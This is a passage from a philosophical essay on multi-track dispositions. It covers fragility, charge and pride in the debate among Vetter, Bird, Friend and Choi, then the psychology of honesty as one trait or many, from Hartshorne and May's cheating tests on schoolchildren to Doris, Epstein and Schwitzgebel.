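The formula is also less informative than it looks, because it is necessarily true of exactly the same vases as the conjunction that left out Ming's breaking at 8 newtons. A vase has a threshold of at most 10 newtons if and only if it breaks at every force of 10 newtons or more. The improvement comes entirely from the rule that a vase's own threshold determines which breakings count as manifestations of its fragility. Two people could agree about which vases are fragile in every possible situation and still disagree about whether Ming manifested its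 fragility when it broke at 8 newtons.

Putting each vase's own threshold into the "if" clause does not solve the problem. The conditional "it would break if struck with a force at or above its own breaking threshold" is true of all three vases, and every breaking by a blow at or above the threshold falls under it, so it meets Vetter's two conditions for the disposition to break if struck. But it is also true of the brass vase and of an anvil, because a thing's breaking threshold is by definition the force from which it breaks. The conditional amounts to "stressed enough" with a number attached. An adequate conditional evidently must also not be true of things that lack the disposition. Vetter's conditions do not include this requirement, though she offered them only as minimum requirements. We could add that the threshold must be at most 10 newtons, but then only this addition would separate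 Ming from the anvil, and it is itself a claim about what would happen under infinitely many different blows.

Friend and Kimpton-Nye propose a more careful relative of the formula. They describe dispositions with structural equations, which scientists use to represent how one variable depends causally on another. Such an equation covers a whole array of conditionals. For a vase, it might connect harder blows with worse damage, so that a bump chips it, a knock splits it and a heavier blow shatters it. Fragility does not determine a particular equation, since different equations describe Ming and Meissen porcelain. Friend and Kimpton-Nye suggest that it limits us to a range of equations, perhaps those on which greater stress leads to more breaking. Oobleck, a mixture of cornstarch and water, shows why the range is limited. It gives way under a gentle push but resists a sharp blow, so it is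 not fragile, although it breaks easily under some stresses.

Friend and Kimpton-Nye claim that ordinary speakers can grasp a short equation even though it covers infinitely many conditionals. They do not claim that this makes fragility single-track, but their claim is a good answer to the complaint that nobody could learn an endless list. The equation also relates the tracks to one another, which the bare list did not. If we know Ming's threshold, we can work out that it would survive 4 newtons and break at 6.

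We cannot work out from this what Ming would do in a hot oven. Thresholds for blows are measured in newtons, and thresholds for changes of temperature in degrees. To extend the formula to every way of being fragile, we would need a separate threshold for each kind of stimulus, and a rule for how many of these thresholds must be low, and how low, for the thing to count as fragile. That rule would have to weigh newtons against degrees, which is the difficulty Manley and Wasserman met when they tried to compare sets of cases. The one-formula reply therefore has some force against Vetter's argument from amounts but very little against her argument from kinds.

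We still need to explain why a threshold for blows and a threshold for heat should belong to the same disposition. In *Vetter on Multi-Track Dispositions*, Choi accuses Vetter of neglecting this kind of question. Vetter gives a tempting answer, that each is a way in which the thing can break easily, and infers that we should define fragility by the breaking alone.

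## Whether the trait or its tracks come first: Ellis, Bird, Vetter and Choi (2001–2025)

If breaking alone defines fragility, no particular force or temperature is part of what fragility is, and Ming's disposition to break under a blow of exactly 8 newtons is a consequence of its fragility. Many philosophers who believe in real powers assume the reverse, that a vase is fragile because it has a great many such exact dispositions. The two sides can agree about how any vase would behave, but they disagree about which is more basic, in the sense that the other depends on it. A pile of bricks depends on the bricks, whereas the northern and southern hemispheres seem to depend on the globe, since we get them only by dividing it.

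### Umbrella words and building blocks

Brian Ellis defended dispositional essentialism, the view that some natural properties are dispositions by their very nature, so that nothing could have an electron's charge without being disposed to repel electrons. Vetter reads his *Scientific Essentialism* (2001) as an "austere" version, on which the only real dispositions are exact, single-track ones and "fragile" is an umbrella word for a group of them. A kitchen is well equipped because it has knives, pans and an oven, with no further item that makes it so. Similarly, on the austere view, a vase can truly be called fragile, but it has no property of fragility besides the exact dispositions. In Friend and Kimpton-Nye's terms, fragility is then "predicatory", meaning that we commit ourselves only to true sentences about it, rather than "ontic", meaning that it is part of what makes such sentences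 true.

Some of Ellis's earlier work fits this reading. In *Dispositional essentialism*, Ellis and Lierse (1994) offered a realist account of only "some dispositional terms", and tied real dispositions to natural kinds of processes. China cracks, parchment crumbles and a house of cards collapses. If these are different kinds of process, "fragile" is unlikely to be one of the terms their account covers.

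But Vetter says only that Ellis "seems" to be austere, and there is some reason to doubt it. According to the University of St Andrews' *Ellis The philosophy of nature Handout 3* (2016), Ellis thought that most essential properties are exact quantities, such as unit mass or the charge of an electron. An electron's charge is exact, but the force between two electrons differs at every distance, so by Vetter's standard the charge has infinitely many tracks. If Ellis counted it as a single real property, he was not restricting reality to single-track dispositions. The austere view is still possible, whether or not Ellis held it.

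Alexander Bird took a more moderate position in *Nature's Metaphysics* (2007). He called a disposition "pure" if we can describe it as a relation between one stimulus and one manifestation, and "impure" otherwise. He accepted that there are impure dispositions but held that no fundamental property is impure, because impure dispositions "are really conjunctions of pure dispositions", and the pure ones are closer to being fundamental (quoted in Vetter 2012, *Dispositional Essentialism and the Laws of Nature*). Tugby (2013), in *Graph-Theoretic Models of Dispositional Structures*, describes how this view shaped Bird's diagrams of nature, in which points stand for properties and arrows lead from each property to its manifestations. In a diagram of the fundamental properties, at most one manifestation arrow may leave each point.

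Tugby illustrates Bird's claim with the ability to speak French. Someone who has this ability has many single-track dispositions, such as the disposition to answer a specific question in a specific way. On Bird's view, to ascribe the ability is to ascribe all of these dispositions together. This is a poor example for Bird, because a fluent speaker may lack any one of them as long as she has enough of the others, so the ability is not their conjunction. Charge is a better example, because everything with an electron's charge has all of the tracks.

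Vetter defends a third position, that the general disposition is at least as basic as the exact ones. She objects that the other two views turn an ordinary disposition into "a beast of infinitely many heads". She grants that complexity does not refute a view, but considers it a drawback if a simpler view is available.

### From complex descriptions to complex properties

Bird argues that because "has an electron's charge" is equivalent to an infinite conjunction, the charge itself is an infinite conjunction. Vetter accepts the equivalence but rejects the inference. She notes that we can describe greenness correctly but at length using Nelson Goodman's words "grue" and "bleen", and that this does not make greenness complex. We can define grue and bleen in terms of green and blue, or green and blue in terms of grue and bleen, so the fact that one pair can define the other does not show which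 is more basic.

The same holds for quantities. A woman is exactly 1.7 metres tall if and only if she is taller than every length below 1.7 metres and not taller than any other length. The second condition is also an infinite conjunction, but hardly anyone would conclude that her height consists of infinitely many facts about which lengths she exceeds.

Bird therefore needs a further premise, that the list of conditionals specifies what the property *is*. Vetter thinks Bird took this premise from the usual conception of dispositions. If every disposition is by nature a link between a stimulus and a manifestation, anything more complicated must be a collection of such links. Bird's conclusion then follows from his definition of dispositions rather than from any discovery about charge.

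This argument removes a reason for thinking that fragility is complex, but it does not show that fragility is simple. If someone coined a word for things that are both brittle and soluble, its definition would be complex, and so would the property. We need other evidence to decide whether fragility is more like greenness or more like this compound. For colour, the evidence is that green things resemble one another in colour and grue things need not. For charge, Vetter appeals to the laws of physics.

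Vetter argues that the dispositions to break at 8 newtons and at 9 newtons are not determinates, or exact forms, of fragility. Scarlet and crimson are determinates of the determinable red, and they exclude each other, since nothing can be scarlet and crimson all over at the same time. But if Ming's threshold is 5 newtons, it must have both dispositions to break.

Friend (2023), in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions* (*Ergo*), accepts this objection for tracks but not for thresholds. Ming cannot have a threshold of both 5 and 5.5 newtons. Fragility can therefore still be a determinable if its determinates are exact degrees of fragility. Each degree in turn has infinitely many tracks, so there are three levels to put in order instead of two.

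| | Charge | Fragility under blows | Pride |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trait | being charged | being fragile | being proud |
| Exact form of the trait | having an electron's charge | breaking under any blow of 5 newtons or more | the particular pride of Elizabeth Bennet |
| One exact track | repelling an electron 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres away with 8.2 × 10⁻⁸ newtons | breaking under a blow of exactly 8.35 newtons | refusing one particular offer, made in one particular way |

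Many philosophers hold that a thing is red because it is scarlet, and Friend suggests that a general disposition such as buoyancy may depend on its exact forms in the same way. If so, Ming is fragile because its threshold is 5 newtons, and the general trait is less basic than the exact degree. This helps Bird only if the exact degree also depends on the tracks. Someone could hold that the exact degree, which lies between the general trait and the tracks, is the most basic of the three, and that we get "fragile" by generalising from it and the individual tracks by dividing it up. Ellis's examples, unit mass and the electron's charge, belong at this middle level.

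### Coulomb's law as a pattern in need of explanation

By Coulomb's law, two electrons 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres apart, about the radius of a hydrogen atom, repel each other with a force of about 8.2 × 10⁻⁸ newtons. At twice the distance the force is a quarter as strong, about 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ newtons, and at three times the distance it is a ninth as strong, about 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ newtons. On Bird's view, each of these forces is the manifestation of a different pure disposition, and there are infinitely many more such dispositions for the distances in between.

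Vetter argues that this undermines one of the main attractions of dispositional essentialism, its promise to explain the laws of nature. On this view, if a property is by nature the disposition to give manifestation *M* in response to stimulus *S*, then whatever has the property and undergoes *S* must give *M*, and that is a law. Applied to a pure disposition, this yields the law that anything with an electron's charge, 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres from another such charge, exerts a force of 8.2 × 10⁻⁸ newtons. There is another such law for each distance and each size of the other charge. But Coulomb's law is not one of them, since no single pure disposition covers more than one distance.

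We still lack an explanation of why the separate laws fit together. Doubling the distance always divides the force by four. If the dispositions at the two distances are separate properties, nothing in the nature of either explains why the second force is a quarter of the first rather than half. Bird does call the conjunction for charge "natural or non-accidental". Vetter agrees, but asks what makes it so on Bird's view.

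Her argument is especially awkward for Bird because he had used the same reasoning against others. Some philosophers think a law is just a regularity, so the law that all *F*s are *G*s is nothing more than the fact that this *F* is *G*, that *F* is *G*, and so on. Bird objected that a regularity cannot explain its instances, because it just is the instances taken together. By the same standard, a conjunction of pure dispositions cannot explain why its members follow one formula. Vetter adds that Bird's rivals are better off here. A regularity theorist can treat the similarity among the exact laws as one more regularity. Armstrong, who held that a law is a relation of necessitation between properties, can add a further law that connects the exact ones. Bird cannot impose a further pattern on the laws, because on his view laws come only from the properties themselves.

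The problem arises for any law in which one quantity depends mathematically on another, so it would remain even if, as Bird has suggested, truly fundamental laws contain no constants like the *k* in Coulomb's law. Bird could instead accept the pattern as a basic fact about which pure dispositions occur together. That is consistent, but it gives up the explanation that made the theory attractive.

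The unity view leaves one fact without further explanation, in place of infinitely many that happen to agree. A defender of Bird might still object, with some justice, that if charge is by nature the disposition to exert whatever force Coulomb's law requires, then explaining the pattern by charge sounds rather like explaining sleep by a soporific power. According to Metaphysics of Entanglement's *Potentiality Chapter 2*, a handout on Vetter's book *Potentiality* (2015), Vetter also prefers one disposition to infinitely many that do the same work. The handout also reports her argument from the laws. The most fundamental laws relate general quantities such as force and distance, whereas a law about one exact distance would explain very little. If the general laws are more fundamental, Vetter reasons, then so are the general dispositions they describe.

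A regularity theorist could reject this last step by accepting that Coulomb's law is the more fundamental law but denying that it depends on any property of its own. The step is much harder to reject for someone who already thinks that laws depend on dispositions, as Bird does.

Vetter adds that, "by extension", fragility is prior to the disposition to break if struck with exactly 8.35 newtons. This extension is weaker than the original argument because Coulomb's law connects all the tracks of charge, while fragility appears in no law of nature. Ming's tracks for blows do form a pattern, since a vase that breaks at 5 newtons also breaks at 6 and 7, and Bird would have to explain that pattern too. But the pattern belongs to Ming's exact degree of fragility and covers only blows. No known formula lets us calculate the temperature at which Ming would crack in the oven from its threshold for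 blows.

### One equation, many conditionals

Vetter takes the multitude of tracks as a reason to stop describing dispositions with conditionals. Friend thinks it is a reason to write the conditionals more economically, as structural equations. Friend's first proposal is

*D*(*x*) = *d* if and only if *M*(*x*) ⇐ *f*(*S*₁, ..., *S*ₙ),

where *D* is the disposition, *d* its degree, *M* the manifestation and each *S* a stimulus. The arrow means "depends causally on".

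One of Friend's examples is specific heat capacity, which determines how much a material warms as it absorbs heat. The temperature rises by *Q*/(*cm*), where *Q* is the heat, *m* the mass and *c* the specific heat capacity. For water, *c* is about 4,200 joules per kilogram per degree, so 4,200 joules warm a kilogram by one degree, 8,400 joules warm it by two, and 4,200 joules warm two kilograms by half a degree. Anything with exactly this specific heat capacity must satisfy all these conditionals and infinitely many others, which makes the disposition conjunctively multi-track. The carrying capacity of an environment and the price elasticity of a commodity are also conjunctively multi-track, so such dispositions are not confined to physics.

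The equation also contains conditionals about what would *not* happen. Suppose a fishing line is hauling a stone upwards. The stone would rise if someone placed it in water, because it would be rising anyway, so the simple conditional analysis wrongly classifies it as buoyant. Friend's analysis excludes the stone because its rising does not depend on the water. But this requirement would also exclude a buoyant cork on a moving line, which would rise without water too. Friend therefore requires only that the equation be a special case of the full one, which includes whatever else is acting on the object. A cork tied to a weight does not rise in water, but setting the weight's influence to zero in the full equation recovers the simple link between water and rising.

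Friend answers Vetter's complaint about complexity by arguing that an infinite set of conditionals is objectionable only if they have little to do with one another. A short equation that covers them all shows how closely they are connected. This is convincing about the description, but it leaves open whether the trait or its tracks come first. Friend's analysis is about predicatory properties, so it is compatible with one equation describing infinitely many separate dispositions.

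To explain what underlies the equation, Friend turns to Max Kistler's discussion of electrical conductivity. In a copper wire, an electric field of 0.01 volts per metre produces a current density of about 600,000 amperes per square metre, and a field of 0.02 produces twice that. Kistler argues that one property of the wire, its conductivity, best explains all these single-track dispositions and contributes causally to the current in every field. He therefore agrees with Vetter that the general property comes first, but he keeps the conditionals. So we can accept one of Vetter's conclusions without the other. The Coulomb argument is a reason not to treat charge as a compound, but we can still describe charge by what would happen at each distance.

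Friend grants that Kistler's proposal is less plausible for fragility or buoyancy in general, whose bearers have different tracks. But he thinks these general dispositions need no unifying property, because a thing can be buoyant simply by having one of the exact forms of buoyancy.

### Able to break easily

Vetter's own alternative starts from ordinary words. Vetter notes that the endings "-able", "-ible" and "-ile" usually mean "can". The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "soluble" as "capable of being melted or dissolved" and "fragile" as "liable to break or be broken". These definitions mention a manifestation and no stimulus. She does not think that dictionaries settle questions about properties, but she does think they shift the burden of proof, since the supposed link between dispositions and conditionals rests mainly on philosophers' intuitions. To a first approximation, then:

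*x* is fragile if and only if *x* can break easily.

On this possibility account, a disposition's manifestation alone makes it the disposition it is. Lowe, who thought that each power has one fundamental type of manifestation, had proposed something similar in 2011. Stimuli matter only because they are some of the many ways the manifestation can come about. The account therefore also covers dispositions with no particular stimulus, such as Michael Fara's examples of a man's disposition to stutter and a drainpipe's disposition to leak.

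The account avoids the vase argument because "can" is easier to satisfy than "would". A light tap that Ming survives makes "it would break if struck" false, but "it can break" is true as long as Ming breaks in some relevant situation. It also doesn't matter that vases break in different ways, since a vase that would break into two pieces and one that would break into a thousand can both break.

Vetter holds a vase's own make-up fixed and varies its surroundings as widely as possible, because otherwise a vase wrapped in styrofoam could not break easily, while one standing in front of a bulldozer could. We then consider the same range of situations for both vases, with no preference for bulldozers or styrofoam.

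The possibility account needs the word "easily" because bricks and steel bridges can break too. Vetter offers two ways to understand it. In terms of closeness, a thing breaks more easily the less a situation has to differ from some standard one for it to break. In terms of proportion, a thing breaks more easily the larger the share of relevant situations in which it breaks. Proportion brings back Manley and Wasserman's problem of comparing infinite sets of cases. Closeness has a similar problem, because we have to decide whether a hot oven differs more from the standard situation than a hard knock does. So the possibility account is simpler in form than an infinite list, but some of the complexity remains in explaining "easily".

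Those who believe in real powers can also say that a glass can break easily *because* it is fragile, and that powers and their degrees are basic, so we do not have to compute a degree from a set of situations. Vetter developed this view in *Potentiality*, where "potentiality" is the general term for what a thing has when it can do something. A fragile vase has the potentiality to break to a high enough degree for the context, and a brick has the same potentiality to a lower degree. On this theory, something is possible because things have potentialities that could bring it about, directly or through a series of steps. The realist can then treat the proportion of situations in which an object breaks as evidence of the degree, not as its definition. But it is still unclear how one degree can cover both an object that breaks easily when struck and one that breaks easily when heated.

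Charge is a harder case than fragility for this account. An electron *can* exert a force of 8.2 × 10⁻⁸ newtons, but that doesn't specify the distance at which it would do so. To capture Coulomb's law, Vetter has to put the whole formula into the manifestation, so that charge is a disposition to exert a force that varies with distance and charge as the law requires. Vetter had already suggested something like this in 2012, a disposition with a mathematical function in place of a separate stimulus and manifestation. *Possibility and the analysis of dispositions* (2020) objects to a related step, arguing that if some manifestations are themselves conditional, Vetter's account loses an advantage in dealing with possibilities that are not conditional. The defence of the account against conditionals is also less impressive if they return inside the manifestation.

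### Pride has no equivalent of breaking

Vetter observes that a disposition's manifestations are generally more alike than its stimuli. A fragile glass, for example, can be broken by a tap with a spoon, a soprano's high note or a change of temperature. But in the case of pride, refusing help is as different from brooding over a slight as an offer of help is from an insult. The possibility account unites a disposition's tracks through a manifestation they all share, so applying it to pride requires identifying what these responses have in common.

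If we say that a proud woman can easily refuse help, can easily brood, can easily resent advice, and so on, her pride is a conjunction of possibilities. This is the conjunction view again, with "can" in place of "would". If we say instead that she can easily refuse help *or* brood *or* resent advice, it is enough that she can easily do one of these things. A shy woman who finds it hard to accept help, and who has no other sign of pride, would then count as proud. Vases did not raise this problem, because breaking into two pieces and breaking into a thousand are both breaking, whereas refusing help is not in the same way a form of pride.

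A better reply models other traits on irascibility. An irascible man gets angry easily, and anger is a single manifestation, though it may lead to shouting, sulking or slamming doors. Perhaps a proud woman is one whose sense of her own worth is easily hurt, and that hurt leads to her refusals and brooding. This seems promising for some traits. A gregarious person readily seeks company, which covers joining clubs, sitting down at an occupied table and telephoning friends, though it does not obviously cover being gloomy when alone.

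However, the reply moves the question about unity from the trait to the state. The possibility account does not explain why shouting and sulking are both expressions of anger. With anger, we have some independent evidence of a common state, such as what people report feeling and how their bodies react. It is less clear that one feeling lies behind everything Elizabeth Bennet does out of pride. She may calmly refuse an offer because she thinks it beneath her.

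Hardness is difficult for Vetter's possibility account for another reason. We *cannot* easily dent a hard thing, so hardness is marked by an inability. Vetter could say that a hard thing has the potentiality to resist denting, but this would not cover the other items on Ryle's list, such as the sharp sound it makes when struck and the pain of walking into it. The account works well enough if we define hardness as engineers do, because their definition leaves these items out. It thus fits best where a word already singles out one kind of outcome.

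### When are two dispositions tracks of one?

In *Vetter on Multi-Track Dispositions*, Choi objects that Vetter never says under what conditions two apparently unrelated dispositions are "sub-track" dispositions of the same one. Lowe had made a similar demand of Heil about the electron. The objection affects Vetter's argument that fragility is multi-track. She points out that the glass can break under a spoon and the old chair can split in a warmer room, and she takes both to be manifestations of fragility. Someone could reply that the glass manifests one disposition and the chair another, and that "fragile" is a word for either. Then no single disposition in the example would have two kinds of stimulus, and the argument from kinds would show only that the word is ambiguous or loose. To answer, Vetter needs a reason for counting one disposition rather than two.

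Vetter's definition of "multi-track" does not distinguish a unified disposition from an arbitrary pair, so meeting the definition does not show that a trait is unified. For example, no single conditional is adequate to the compound of brittleness and solubility, because some of its manifestations are breakings and others are dissolvings. By her definition, the compound is therefore multi-track, like fragility, although it is plainly two dispositions under one name.

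The argument from amounts is less vulnerable to this objection. Choi's wording concerns dispositions that are *apparently* unrelated, and it is hard to believe that breaking under 8 newtons and breaking under 9 are unrelated dispositions of the same vase. So even if the objection succeeds against the examples of spoons and warm rooms, Ming, Meissen and Amphora still show that no single conditional describes the disposition to break if struck.

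Vetter's best reply is that the possibility account contains the missing criterion: two tracks belong to the same disposition if they end in the same manifestation. This gives the right answer for the glass and the chair, since both break, and it separates brittleness from solubility. But it also groups things we would keep apart. A firework in a sturdy case bursts when someone lights its fuse, and few people would call it fragile for that reason. Defining the manifestation more narrowly, perhaps as breaking under stress, would exclude the firework, but it would also bring a kind of stimulus back into the definition. The criterion also assigns the tracks of pride to different dispositions, because they end in different behaviour.

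The Coulomb argument suggests another criterion, that tracks belong together if one law or equation generates them. This explains well why an electron's repulsions at two distances are manifestations of one charge, but it is either too strict or too lax for everyday traits. No law connects fragility under blows with fragility under heat, yet if any equation will do, we can write one for the brittle and soluble compound, with being struck and being immersed as its two stimuli. Friend meets a related limit with mimics, such as an object that rises in a liquid only because its underside reacts chemically with the liquid. To exclude these, Friend has to mention the underlying process as well as the equation.

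Choi also appeals to causal bases. Different bases would explain why the firework's bursting and a glass's breaking manifest different dispositions, since a charge of gunpowder is responsible for one and weak resistance to cracking for the other. But as we saw with copper and absorbent cloth, the shared-basis test sometimes joins dispositions that we count as two and sometimes splits what we count as one. In an abstract listed on PhilArchive's *Citations of Multi-track dispositions*, María Ferreira Ruiz and Fabian Hundertmark say that nobody has investigated the concept of a causal basis systematically. They propose that a basis must be a possible cause of the manifestation and that the object's having the disposition must depend on it. This clarifies what bases are, but copper's free electrons seem to meet both conditions for each kind of conduction, so a shared basis would still not make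 the two dispositions one.

Choi is therefore right that Vetter needs to give a criterion, although there may not be one that works for fragility, charge and pride. We have a law for charge and a common outcome for fragility, but we have neither for pride, and nobody has identified a basis for it in the brain. We can still observe whether people who refuse help out of pride also brood over slights. If they do, something probably connects the two dispositions, though it might be a common cause of two traits rather than a single trait.

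## Human honesty as one trait or many local ones (1928–2013)

In the 1920s, the American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when detection seemed impossible, and compared each child's behaviour across settings. Croom (2014), in *Vindicating virtue*, puts the sample at 10,865 children aged 8 to 16, from 23 communities across the United States. Hartshorne and May used 33 behavioural tests in classrooms, at home, at play and in athletics, and some of these tests measured altruism or self-control instead of honesty.

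### Cheating, lying and stealing

In one classroom test, the researchers collected the children's papers, secretly copied the answers, and returned the papers with a key so that the children could mark their own work. The researchers could then use the copies to identify anyone who had changed an answer. In athletic contests, children reported their own scores, which the researchers compared with the children's results under supervision. To test for stealing, the researchers handed out puzzle boxes with a coin inside and noted who kept it. To detect lying, they asked children whether they had cheated, or whether they always did good things that hardly any child always does.

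They then calculated how well a child's conduct on one test predicted the same child's conduct on another. This correlation is 1 if the two tests put the children in the same order and 0 if one result does not help predict the other. The average correlation was low, usually quoted as 0.23 for the tests of deceit, though Croom gives about 0.20 for all the measures together and 0.23 for altruism. If scores follow the usual bell-shaped curve, a correlation of 0.23 means that about 57 per cent of the children in the more honest half on one test would also be in the more honest half on another, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

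Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not an "inner entity" but "a function of the situation". In their view, a child learns many specific habits, such as not copying in arithmetic or not taking coins, with no general honesty underlying them. The correlations between their tests gave this view some support, since a single trait of honesty might seem to require much higher ones.

### Local traits

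The American psychologist Walter Mischel revived this line of thought in 1968, when he called the usual conception of personality traits "untenable". John Doris brought it into moral philosophy in *Lack of Character* (2002). The chapter *Character and Consistency* distinguishes the stability and the consistency that we expect of someone with a trait. Stability means behaving in the same way whenever much the same situation recurs, and consistency means doing so across widely different situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) illustrates this with temperance. A temperate woman who eats moderately every time she goes to a restaurant shows stability. If she is also moderate at home, at airports, and in drink and sex, she shows consistency.

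Doris accepted that people are often stable but denied that they are often consistent. He concluded that most people have local traits, each confined to a narrow kind of situation. *Virtue, Character and Situation* (Webber 2006) mentions a local courage in sailing in rough weather. Similarly, a boy might be honest in spelling tests year after year but cheat at games whenever he can.

Honesty in spelling tests looks much like a single-track disposition. It pairs one sort of occasion with one sort of response, as a smoking habit does, and Doris expected local traits to be "extremely fine-grained". But he required only that people with a trait behave accordingly with a probability markedly above chance, so a boy who is honest in spelling tests may occasionally cheat in one. By contrast, a vase disposed to break under a blow of exactly 8.35 newtons will break whenever it receives one, unless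 something interferes.

Spelling tests also tempt children to different degrees. One girl may resist until she is in danger of failing the year, while another gives in as soon as the teacher leaves the room. Both may count as honest in spelling tests, just as Ming and Meissen are both fragile, so by Vetter's definition this local trait has many tracks. The trait may also involve a motive, which a track need not. Doris thought that an honest person presumably behaves honestly because she values forthrightness.

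A philosopher can stipulate the stimulus of a single-track disposition, down to the newton, but the boundaries of a local trait depend on how people behave. If boys who are honest in spelling tests were nearly always honest in arithmetic tests too, we would have to credit them with the wider trait of honesty in schoolwork.

Doris's conclusion is different from the conjunction view, which holds that honesty consists of honesty in spelling tests, honesty with money, honesty with friends and so on, all possessed together. Doris claimed that few people have anything like the full set. Someone who holds the unity view can agree with him and say that honesty is a single property that few people have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that psychology experiments cannot show that there is no such property as compassion. Doris also allowed that a few people may be virtuous.

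Doris used compassion as his main test case and relied on experiments in which a trivial change of circumstances altered how many people helped a stranger. In a 1972 study, 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a payphone helped a woman pick up her dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. Other researchers have had trouble replicating this. In a 1973 study, 63 per cent of seminary students who had time to spare helped a man slumped in an alley, but only 10 per cent of those in a great hurry did.

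These experiments are weaker evidence for local traits than Hartshorne and May's, because the experimenters observed each person only once. Hurry may make all the students less helpful, while those who are usually most helpful still help more than the rest. To find out whether the same people are helpful in different situations, we have to observe each person in several, as Hartshorne and May did.

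Even then, someone has to decide which acts to group together. The philosopher Rachana Kamtekar argued against Doris that we should judge people's consistency by their own values and goals. A boy who lets a friend copy his answers may see this as loyalty, and would be ashamed to copy anything himself. An observer who scores both acts as cheating will find him inconsistent, though he has followed one rule throughout. This could explain some of the low correlations, but hardly all. A child who alters his own answers and returns the coin is unlikely to have a principle that allows altering answers but forbids keeping the coin.

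### Averaging over many acts

In 1979, the American psychologist Seymour Epstein objected that the sceptics had relied too heavily on single acts. He found that people's averages over many days agreed far better than their records for single days. Diener and Larsen (1984) explain why in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*. A single response depends on mood, setting and many other things besides the trait, and these influences tend to cancel out over repeated occasions. Similarly, an examiner who asks one question learns little about how much French a student knows, because the student may happen to have studied that topic.

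The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists have long used to construct tests, gives the size of the improvement. If *k* tests correlate with one another at *r* on average, then the reliability of their total is

*r*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The reliability is the correlation that we should expect between this total and the total from another *k* tests of the same sort. For nine tests that correlate at 0.23, it is

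(9 × 0.23) / (1 + 8 × 0.23) = 2.07 / 2.84 ≈ 0.73.

With Croom's figure of 0.20, the correlation between two sets of nine tests would be about 0.69. The formula works because what the tests have in common adds up across them, while the peculiarities of each test partly cancel. If two such sets correlate at 0.73, about 76 per cent of the more honest half on one set would also be in the more honest half on the other.

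We can also work out how well the total predicts what a child will do on one further test.

| Number of tests in the total | Correlation with another total of the same length | Correlation with one further test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The last column never rises above 0.48, the square root of 0.23, however many tests we add. Epstein and Doris can therefore both be right about the children. A child's average honesty over a year is fairly predictable, as Epstein argued, but nobody can say with much confidence whether that child will keep the coin on a given day, which is Doris's point.

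What an average measures depends on what we average over. Diener and Larsen cite Mischel's opinion that behaviour is substantially stable over time but only slightly consistent across situations. A total of thirty spelling tests may be very reliable but measure only honesty in spelling tests, and Doris would readily accept that result. Only a total that covers classrooms, playgrounds and shops bears on honesty in general. Epstein warned in another paper that inappropriate aggregation can lose information and even make a measure less reliable.

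### One honesty or a thousand habits

Even if the figure of 0.73 is correct, it does not show that the total measures a single property, such as the children's honesty. The formula depends only on how strongly the tests correlate, whatever the reason for the correlation.

On the unity view, each child has some degree of honesty that affects her conduct in every test, and many other influences each affect only one test. If differences in honesty account for 23 per cent of the variation in each test's scores, and the tests have nothing else in common, then any two tests correlate at 0.23. The total score on the nine tests has a reliability of 0.73, because the influence of honesty adds up across tests while the other influences partly cancel.

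Suppose instead that there is no such property, only a thousand unrelated habits of equal importance, such as being afraid of a certain teacher or not liking to touch other people's things. A child who has one of them is no more likely to have any other. Each test draws on 230 of these habits, picked at random, so any two tests will have about 53 in common (23 per cent of 230). Their correlation is 53/230, or about 0.23, so nine tests again give a total with a reliability of 0.73. Yet it is very unlikely that even one habit plays a part in all nine tests.

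The English psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed a model of this kind in 1916. His opponent Charles Spearman, one of the two men the formula is named after, thought that correlations between school subjects revealed a single general intelligence. Statisticians still cannot tell from the correlations alone which kind of model is correct.

The second model suits the conjunction view, or at least the broader view that honesty is just a collection of narrower dispositions. It does not show that the unity view is false, because both models fit the same numbers. Psychologists who only want to predict behaviour do not need to choose between the views. In *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, Buss and Craik (1983) assess how dominant people are by counting their dominant acts, and expect those with higher counts to go on performing more of them. An insurer likewise predicts next year's claims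 from past claims, without assuming that one property of a driver underlies every accident.

Low correlations do not refute the unity view either. A single honesty could have a small influence on every test, as in the first model, and we would then expect a correlation of 0.23. Hartshorne and May were therefore too quick to conclude that there is no inner entity. Their results support only the conclusion that such an entity, if it exists, determines rather little of what a child does on any one occasion.

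We could learn more by changing one habit and observing the others. Suppose a teacher persuades some children not to alter their marks. If she has done this by making them more honest, they should also become somewhat less likely to keep the coin, cheat at games and lie. If she has changed only the habits involved in marking, their behavior should change only in tests that draw on the same habits. The results would still need careful interpretation, since the children may only have learned that adults are watching.

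### Fitting a profile well enough

It is also unclear whether to call a child honest if she is honest in most of the tests but not all of them. If honesty is a conjunction of single-track dispositions, she is not honest, because she lacks at least one of them. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, proposes a more forgiving standard. We associate each trait with a "dispositional stereotype", a cluster of dispositions we regard as typical of it. For a hot temper, the cluster includes getting angry at minor provocations, cooling off slowly after a fight and quickly feeling frustrated. On this account, being hot-tempered is nothing more than matching the cluster well enough.

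Schwitzgebel's main subject is belief. A man who believes there is beer in his fridge will typically say so, look there when he wants one, offer a beer to a thirsty guest, and feel surprised if he finds none. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. The more of them he has, and the more central they are to the stereotype of that belief, the more accurate it is to say he has it. Schwitzgebel also allows for excuses, so if the man keeps quiet about the beer because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb, his silence does not count against the belief.

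This standard is much easier to meet than a strict conjunction. If honesty has ten tracks, and 90 per cent of people have each track independently of the others, then only about 35 per cent have all ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), but about 93 per cent have at least eight. As more tracks are added, the share of people who have them all shrinks towards zero. On a strict conjunction, hardly anyone would have a trait with indefinitely many tracks, like those that interested Ryle.

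Some tracks are more central than others on Schwitzgebel's standard, so counting them isn't enough. A woman who exaggerates her fishing stories and praises ugly presents may still be honest, but one who steals from her employer and lies about it in court probably isn't, even if she too lacks only two of the ten tracks. What counts as "appropriate" also varies with context. A bank hiring a cashier may care more about honesty with money than about honesty in fishing stories. On this view, honesty has much the same structure as knowing French or being fragile, and two people can both be honest enough for our purposes while having different tracks.

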